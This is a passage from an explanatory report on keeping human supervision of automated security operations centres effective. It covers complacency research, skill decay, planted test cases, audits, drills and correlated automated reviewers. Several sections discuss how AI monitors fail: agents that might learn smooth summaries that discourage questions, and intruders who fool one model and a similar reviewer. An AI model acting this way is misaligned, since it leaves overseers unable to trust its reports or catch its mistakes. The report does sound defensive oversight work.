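| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size. An experiment in which people took two seconds longer after a failure counts the same as one in which they took two minutes longer.

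The damage seemed worst when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, which in a SOC is the difference between software that collects evidence about an alert and software that closes the alert. Across the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation for performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a failure, so the correlation is a weak basis for design.

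In their 2018 critique, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the nuclear control room researchers Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Those four show almost none of the predicted pattern. Only one of them, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

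In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report an experiment in which licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator worked through procedures with different degrees of computer support. Awareness of the situation rose with more automation, the reverse of the prediction. Workload and performance after a failure did not change measurably.

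Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections, one of which seems decisive. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself fails, but in the experiment a plant valve did not close while the computer support went on working. Working software may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The equivalent experiment in a SOC would test whether analysts cope with an attack while their software is running.

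The other objections weaken the result further. The study had only eight crews in each condition and did not measure routine performance. Its test of awareness asked operators which readings were important, but a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The operators also reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation, which does fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion.

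*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides by the same researchers, describes an attempt to rank six realistic control-room scenarios by how automated they were. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on which devices the researchers counted and for how long. In their later exploratory study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers identified 17 episodes in which an operator was probably out of the loop, but when they looked more closely, they did not find the expected loss of performance.

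The lumberjack effect has reasonable support in simple tasks, but its size among professionals is unknown. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is little evidence on professionals, but their experiment does little to show that professionals are immune. Even if reactor crews are immune, security analysts may not be, because crews work together and have to practise abnormal events every year. Few SOCs require anything similar of the analysts who would take over from their software.

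### The Patriot crews of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery uses radar to find and classify targets and can engage them largely by itself. On March 23 one of them destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. Ten days later, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

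A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its flight met broad criteria for such missiles. The aircraft did not reply to the battery's electronic request for identification. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and it had focused more on generic threats than on recognising false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited.

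These people were in the loop as defined in section 1, since the missile flew only because they launched it. But their approval added little protection because almost everything they knew about the target came from the system whose output they were approving.

The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, although the case is often described as one of operators made less alert by automation. They did not know enough about the situation, and their passivity was only part of the reason. Much of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not see who was flying where in the wider area. A more active crew would also have lacked this information and would have had only a minute to get it.

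The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It considered the system's largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but recommended more operator control. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. Even a system that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. A crew that trusted every missile classification would be wrong almost a third of the time.

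### Losing the skill

The closest evidence on lost skill comes from medicine. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared 795 examinations done before the AI was introduced with 648 done afterwards without using it. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall was probably real but may have been small.

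It is unclear whether the doctors lost skill. Gan and Gan point out that an observational study can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the patients. Nobody gave the same doctors the same images before and after. Doctors used to a machine that highlights growths may also have searched less carefully without it, much as the people in the complacency experiments did not fully recover when the automatic routine went off. That would be a loss of habit, which they might regain far sooner than a skill. The study isn't evidence against using the AI, since it excludes the examinations in which the AI helped.

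Aviation offers better evidence that practice matters. Gan and Gan describe a test in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. In other simulator tests, pilots who relied on automation had retained their hand control better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. These findings fit the review of skill decay and suggest that years on the job are a poor guarantee that an analyst is ready to take over.

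### A reserve of skill

Gan and Gan turn these concerns into a model of how much skill an organisation keeps when a machine does the checking. It uses the sensitivity *d′* from signal detection theory. Suppose a person and an automated checker look for the same error and their evidence is independent. Then

*d′*² = *b* + *K* + *G*,

where *b* is what an untrained person could tell, *K* is what trained skill adds and *G* is what the checker adds. If the team accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless cases, it detects a share Φ(*d′* − 1.645) of the errors, where Φ is the reverse of the function z. When the checker fails, *G* drops to zero and the team has only *b* + *K*.

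Skill fades each period unless practice or training replaces it, and both cost money. The organisation in the model chooses how much to replace so as to minimise its total cost, including all the harm from missed errors. Although it foresees the loss of skill and isn't complacent, it keeps less skill when it has a better checker, because additional evidence brings diminishing returns. With *b* at 0.25 and *K* at 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection by about 10 percentage points alongside the weakest checker in the example, and by 0.2 points alongside the best.

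| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with chosen numbers, and nobody has measured them in a workplace. They show how Bainbridge's conclusion can follow from sensible management, and that the organisation isn't necessarily wrong. Averaged over working and failed periods, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only during failures, missing 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

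An organisation that wants to guarantee a minimum detection rate during a failure therefore has to make this a separate requirement. In the simulation, guaranteeing 50% detection adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker and nothing to the costs of the other two. A cheaper response is to accept more false alarms while the checker is down. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, it detects 50.6% of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5%.

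Training that begins after the failure comes too late for the first decisions. If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to have an effect, a team that needs skill *K*\* throughout has to start with

*K* ≥ *K*\* / *q*^(*L* − 1).

With *q* at 0.9 and *L* at 4, that is 1.37 times the required skill. A SOC can estimate *K*\* and *q* by testing analysts without their tools on cases with known answers, then repeating the test months later. Each test needs more than 100 attacks and 100 harmless cases, because at that size the standard error of *d′* is about 0.25, too large to detect a modest loss between tests.

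In the model, somebody judges every case, and detection depends on how well they judge it. This leaves out the first problem the example team would face if its software failed, which is the volume of alerts. Three analysts working around the clock at 15 minutes a case could read 288 of the 3,000 alerts that arrive each day. More than 90% would go unread even if the analysts had lost none of their skill.

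### Who trains the next analysts?

Many analysts learn the job by sorting alerts in Tier 1. Bainbridge worried in 1983 that automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. The university SOC that gave its AI agent only to experienced analysts shows how security teams might face the same problem. The policy is sensible, but it needs a supply of analysts who gained their experience without the agent.

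Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin as evidence that AI help can hold back learners. AI assistance affected how people learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, and the outcome depended on how they used the assistant. The experiment covered only the first hours with a new tool, so it is weak evidence of how a person would develop over three years in a SOC.

For SOCs the rest is conjecture, though some arithmetic helps. The example team's analysts see only four of the day's 15 attacks. The ten that the system contains by itself are probably the clearest examples, which a beginner should see first. But with four attacks a day spread over nine shifts, an analyst who works 220 shifts a year still sees about 100. That is plenty of practice if analysts find out afterwards which cases were attacks. Without that feedback, a junior analyst who wrongly dismisses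 an attack learns only that dismissing it caused no trouble.

Juniors may also learn faster from software that gathers the evidence and shows its reasoning than from closing hundreds of duplicate alerts by hand. Analysts learn very little from much of Tier 1 work after the first month. A SOC could check this by having half its new analysts work through raw alerts and half through exceptions, then giving them all the same unaided test after a year.

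### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more plans, actions and explanations than a person can follow, so the person relies on shortcuts and, with less practice at judging evidence, gets worse at it. They cite interviews in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

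The research suggests that approving work without examining it won't maintain anyone's skills, but it doesn't establish that supervising AI erodes them. Much of it concerns people who let AI do a task rather than people who oversaw its work. Although essay writers' brain recordings showed less connectivity while they used a language model, less activity during an easier task isn't a lasting loss of ability. The interviews show that developers take shortcuts, but without an earlier measurement, they don't establish that the developers' skills declined. An analyst who examines an agent's work closely might even gain practice from it.

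Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not measured it. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage questions. The same could happen in a SOC if the system counted every closure an analyst accepted as a correct answer. A SOC can easily avoid this by training only on cases that somebody has independently checked.

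One of the three objections they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must follow as they happen. That difference is real. They also reply that agents improve too quickly for people to adapt, but this is a prediction, and better agents could just as easily make mistakes that are simpler to catch.

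The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. The reply, which seems right, is that this is partly true, but an explanation helps only someone with the attention and knowledge to question it, and no screen design can fix a shift that is too long. The proposed remedies include changes to working hours and roles as well as to software.

A SOC would need human oversight even if its AI were well aligned, meaning that it reliably did what its users intended, because the system could still lose its records or go offline. Some people expect well-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, but Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on people's preferences can't produce them if those people have stopped judging carefully.

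They don't address the objection, which follows from Gan and Gan's model, that a worse overseer with a better system may still miss fewer attacks overall. This objection is strong when failures come at random but much weaker in security, where an intruder who can disable the software also chooses when to do it. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors on average but 78.5% just after the checker fails, and an intruder could time an attack for that period.

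## Ways to keep supervision working

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to help people supervise AI agents, from enforced breaks to planted errors. Hardly anyone has tested these proposals in a security operations center. The best field evidence comes from airports, where security staff also look for attacks that almost never happen.

### Planted test cases

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this exposes screeners to targets more often, gives them feedback and lets the airport measure their performance.

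In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The software aimed to plant a threat in 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the planted ones, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would stop 90% of real weapons.

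One person's score also has to be based on many images to be reliable. Buser and colleagues measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In most of the periods studied, it took roughly 100 images per screener to reach 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Reaching 0.9, the ideal before a score affects someone's job, took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last. The number rose because scores bunched near the top, as screeners had either improved or come to recognise the images.

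Planted targets can also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a letter T that was present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays with feedback raised detection in the others by about the same amount whether the additions were all targets scattered through the task or one short block in which half the displays had a target. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had earlier succeeded with a short block when participants searched for knives and guns. In a later experiment with 32 students, scattered targets raised detection from 68% to 76%.

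However, when students searched for both T and O but all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at detecting the other. A SOC that plants only stolen-password attacks therefore shouldn't expect its analysts to get better at spotting an employee who copies files for a competitor.

Feedback can also be counterproductive. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They found that people were more reluctant to report targets when targets were rare, with no consistent effect on sensitivity. The shift was larger in studies that gave feedback after every case, probably because most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Wolfe's short block avoided this problem by giving feedback only while targets were common. A SOC that confirms every correct dismissal might make its analysts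 more reluctant to raise an alarm, although junior analysts need to learn how their cases turned out. A weekly summary might be a reasonable compromise, but only one of the publications tested delayed feedback.

Suppose the example team adds seven planted attacks a day to its 240 exceptions, which is close to the airport's rate. One case in 22 is then an attack, real or planted, instead of one in 60. If analysts with a sensitivity of 2 adjusted fully to the new rate, and a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm, they would catch 73% of attacks instead of 54%, but they would also flag about 20 harmless cases a day instead of 7. The planted cases take under two hours of work a day, but with three analysts on duty they raise the average wait from 21 minutes to 26. The team would collect about 100 results in two weeks. Because those results are spread over nine shifts a day, an analyst who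 works 220 shifts a year would need about seven months to collect as many. The results are therefore much better for comparing shifts and procedures than for judging individuals.

Planting a test case is harder in a SOC than at an airport, where the test is a single X-ray image. A convincing simulated attack needs matching records in several tools, and an analyst who looks for the malicious file and finds no trace of it will recognise the test. The exercise also has to end before the analyst isolates a real laptop. The greatest danger is that someone mistakes a real attack for a test and waits, so analysts need a way to check immediately whether an alert is a test.

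### Auditing closed alerts

Planting attacks in the exception queue doesn't test the 2,748 alerts that the system closes each day. Suppose the example team re-examines 100 of them, chosen at random. One of the 2,748 is an attack, so the sample has a 3.6% chance of including it. If reviewers catch 83% of attacks when they can't see the system's verdict and 54% when they can, the expected wait for a catch is

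- verdict hidden: 1 / (0.0364 × 0.83) = 33 days
- verdict shown: 1 / (0.0364 × 0.54) = 51 days.

Both catch rates come from Microsoft's phishing trial and may be too high for this audit. In the trial, one email in five was an attack, but these reviewers would see one only about once every 27 days.

At 15 minutes per alert, the audit takes 25 hours of work a day, or more than 800 hours for each attack it catches, so it is mainly useful for measuring how often the system is wrong. A smaller audit can also measure this, but it takes longer to produce a result.

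Even a team that reviews 100 randomly chosen closed alerts a day would need about 82 days to show that the rate of attacks among them is below 1 in 2,748, provided it finds none. By the rule of three, if *n* randomly chosen alerts contain no attack, the team can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3/*n* of all closed alerts. The chance of finding no attacks in the sample is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true rate, and this falls to about 5% when *np* is 3. The team therefore needs about 8,200 reviews, or about 9,900 if reviewers overlook 17% of attacks.

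The team would probably never get that clean sample of 8,200 alerts. If the rate is exactly 1 in 2,748, a sample that size contains three attacks on average and has only a 1 in 20 chance of containing none. If the system wrongly closed just one alert in 12,000, the chance of a clean sample would still be only about 50%. Random audits are better at detecting serious failures. If a faulty update made the system close all 15 attacks that arrive each day, reviewers who couldn't see the system's verdicts would catch the first one in about three days on average.

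Risk-weighted sampling assigns more reviews to alerts where a mistake is more likely or more harmful, such as those the system closed by a narrow margin or those that involve the payroll server. Suppose 500 of the day's closures look risky and 2,248 look safe. The table shows the average time to catch a mistake when the system's verdict is hidden from the reviewer.

| How the team picks 100 alerts | Missed attack looks risky four days in five | Missed attack always looks safe |
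|---|---|---|
| At random | 33 days | 33 days |
| 80 risky, 20 safe | 9 days | 135 days |
| 100 risky | 8 days | Never |

Setting aside 20 reviews for alerts that look safe barely worsens the result in the middle column and is the team's only protection in the right-hand one. Risk ratings often come from the system's own scores, so an attack that the system confidently misjudges looks safe. A weighted sample can still give an overall error rate if the team divides the number of attacks found in each group by the share of that group's alerts it reviewed. Each attack found among the risky closures then counts as about six, and each one found among the safe-looking closures counts as about 112, so a single chance find in the second group could change the estimate greatly.

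Planting known attacks in the audit makes the reviewers' work less monotonous and shows what share of attacks they catch, which the team needs to know to interpret a clean result. If reviewers catch only 60 of 100 planted attacks, the team needs about 13,700 clean reviews instead of the 8,200 that would be enough if they caught every attack.

### Override and rollback drills

Cloudflare's engineers lost minutes in 2019 because they had seldom practised the bypass they needed. To prevent this, Kang and colleagues would require the team to practise a rollback for every reversible action the software can take, and to time the recovery from the start of the rollback until the system is safe again. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the software loses permission for that kind of action until the team passes a new test. Operators must also be able to halt the software through at least two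 independent channels.

Making the automation's authority depend on a recent rehearsal is a good idea because neglecting drills then becomes an immediate problem for the managers who want the automation. But nobody has measured the effect of this in a SOC. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of overrides finish within the time limit, a team needs 59 consecutive successful drills, which takes nearly 15 years at one a quarter or about 14 months at one a week. The night shift needs its own series because it may be much slower. Drills should therefore be small and frequent, such as isolating and releasing a spare laptop.

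Small drills leave out the hardest part of a recovery, restarting services that depend on one another. Rehearsing this on live systems can cause an outage, so teams need to do it on a test copy or during a quiet weekend. Announced drills also make the team look better prepared than it is, because everyone is awake and waiting for the message.

### Rotation and limits on watch length

EU rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes before they take a break or move to another job at the checkpoint. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a test of whether they need to stop so soon. In a laboratory, 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, some with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and others without breaks. Sensitivity didn't fall in either group, and the breaks made no difference to detection,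 but people without breaks reported more distress.

Buser also ran a four-month airport trial comparing 22 screeners who could work for up to an hour, stopping earlier if they felt tired, with 19 who kept to the 20-minute limit. The share of planted threats that screeners found fell over time only when they inspected images at a fast pace. Those who worked longer did not report more distress, so the laboratory finding on distress may not hold at work.

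A 20-minute limit would probably do more harm than good for analysts who spend 15 minutes on each exception, since it would force a handover in the middle of every second case. A SOC has better reason to limit the time people spend watching the live list of automatic actions, which resembles Mackworth's clock task, and to rotate them between that duty, the exception queue and the audits. After each change, the newcomer needs time to learn what is happening. The laboratory result is weak evidence about very rare attacks, because even in its low-prevalence condition one image in eight contained a threat.

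### Periods of manual work

Some regulators require people to keep practising what automation usually does for them. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest that organisations adopt three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum.

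A minimum amount of manual practice is useful only if someone records the practice. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration began encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots did so.

For a SOC, the choice of practice cases matters more than the number of hours. If an analyst on the example team spent one shift a month on raw alerts, that analyst would read about 384 alerts a year and see only two attacks. The ten attacks a day that the system contains by itself are much better material. If each monthly shift included eight of them, with the verdicts removed and harmless cases mixed in, an analyst would see 96 attacks a year, about as many as in the exception queue. The monthly shift takes about 5% of each analyst's working time.

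Practice on past cases can work well. Gan and Gan cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than ordinary clinical training. Attacks that the system recognised by itself are probably the easy ones, so the team should also practise on every attack that the system is known to have missed, including those the audits find.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

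A screen can hide the system's judgement until analysts have recorded their own, a practice Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment. It suits requests for approval, such as a request to isolate the payroll server, and audits of closed alerts. The example team's exceptions don't need it, because the system has not reached a verdict on them.

The main drawback of having an analyst form an independent view is the delay, during which an intruder may finish the attack. In urgent cases, it is better to contain the threat first and have someone review the decision afterwards without seeing the system's reasons.

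The wording of the question also affects how often people miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether there was one. People then found rare targets as easily as common ones, but they had to pick an item in every search. When other researchers added a second question, whether the chosen item really was a target, people again missed rare targets more often. Asking an analyst to name the most suspicious record may therefore improve the search without improving the final decision. Making people wait before they could answer did not eliminate the problem either, so a delay on the "approve" button is unlikely to help much.

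If analysts record a judgement both before and after seeing the system's verdict, planted errors can help show why they miss mistakes. Suppose their first judgement is right in 80 of 100 cases but their final one in only 60. They can recognise the errors but defer to the system, so they may need more confidence or better reasons to disagree. If their first judgement is also right in only 60, they lack skill or evidence. The test fails if analysts enter arbitrary first answers just to see the verdict. They may be tempted to do this, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

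### A second automated reviewer

Software can review far more decisions than people can, and it doesn't tire. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. That figure doesn't show how many of another system's mistakes the check would catch, and two reviewers may fail on the same cases.

Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the shares of attacks that two systems miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The share that both miss is

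*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ × √[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

If two systems each miss 10% of threats and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of threats get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both, and with a correlation of 1, the second system adds nothing. A team that multiplied the two miss rates could therefore underestimate the combined rate by a factor of more than five.

An automated security system and a second system that reviews its decisions are likely to share some errors, because they may use the same language model or read the same incomplete records. Gan and Gan point out that even a human reviewer and a second model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material. An intruder who has found a way to make an attack look harmless to one model may deceive a similar one without further effort. A reviewer that starts from different evidence, such as network traffic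 instead of a laptop's own records, is probably a better choice than a slightly more accurate one that reads the same records as the first system. Hiding the first system's reasoning from the reviewer also helps, but it can't replace records that neither system received.

The second reviewer's false alarms also slow the team down. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the example team's closed alerts, it would add 27 cases a day to the exception queue and raise the average wait with three analysts from 21 minutes to about an hour, but it could find at most one attack a day. Before buying such a reviewer, a team should test it on attacks that the first system wrongly closed, because its accuracy on all alerts is a poor guide to how well it catches those attacks.

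### How to tell whether supervision works

The easiest figures to collect are how often people approve the system's decisions and how often they override them, but neither is informative by itself. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 decisions. The first makes 20 mistakes, and its supervisors reverse all of them. The second makes 100 mistakes, and its supervisors reverse 20. Both teams have an override rate of 2%, but the second leaves 80 mistakes uncorrected. A third team could also reach 2% by reversing 20 correct decisions.

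A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since it may mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped reading the cases. Mitchell and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs can show where to look more closely, but they shouldn't become targets, because an analyst can easily leave a case open for ten minutes without reading it. An organization could also use the same records to monitor staff for other purposes.

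*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a better starting point. In its framework, human oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The paper distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this, and a SOC can measure each with the methods above.

| Form of oversight | Question for a SOC | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Can analysts take over when the system fails? | Detection without the system, and the slowest takeovers in unannounced drills |
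| Error detection | Do analysts catch wrong decisions in time? | The share of planted errors reversed before harm, and the share of correct decisions reversed |
| Synergy | Do people and software together do better than either alone? | Errors by analysts, by software and by both together on the same cases |

The model by Gan and Gan, in which the squares of independent sensitivities add, also predicts how well people and software should perform together if people use all the evidence. An analyst with a sensitivity of 1.5 and software with a sensitivity of 2 should reach 2.5 together. With false alarms on 5% of harmless cases, the software alone would then catch 64% of attacks and the pair 80%. If the pair catches only 67% in a test, the analyst adds little, either because both see the same evidence or because the analyst defers to the software. Such tests also need many harmless cases. With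 100 attacks, increasing the harmless cases from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of the sensitivity by about a third.

The framework also helps explain why a team scores badly. Gaube and colleagues ask separately whether the overseer has the right information, notices it, interprets it correctly, is able to act, and has a suitable action available. Suppose analysts fail to reverse a planted wrong closure. If nobody opened the record, the team needs better sampling. If an analyst opened it but missed the key line, a clearer display may help. An analyst who saw the line but misjudged it needs training, and one who understood it but couldn't reopen the case needs permission to do so.

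Gaube and colleagues' framework distinguishes real-time oversight of single decisions from systemic oversight, which means finding patterns and changing the system, and compliance oversight, which means enforcing legal and contractual duties. Audit results therefore need to reach the engineers who set the thresholds as well as the analysts on shift. The framework has had little testing. Its developers tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on a security operations center, and they list how to evaluate oversight as an open question.

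Harm is hard to measure directly because a SOC may never learn of the attacks it missed. The supercomputing centre learned of some only because account owners or other parties reported them. A team can at least record how it learned of each attack. If outsiders report a growing share, the system and its supervisors are probably missing more attacks.
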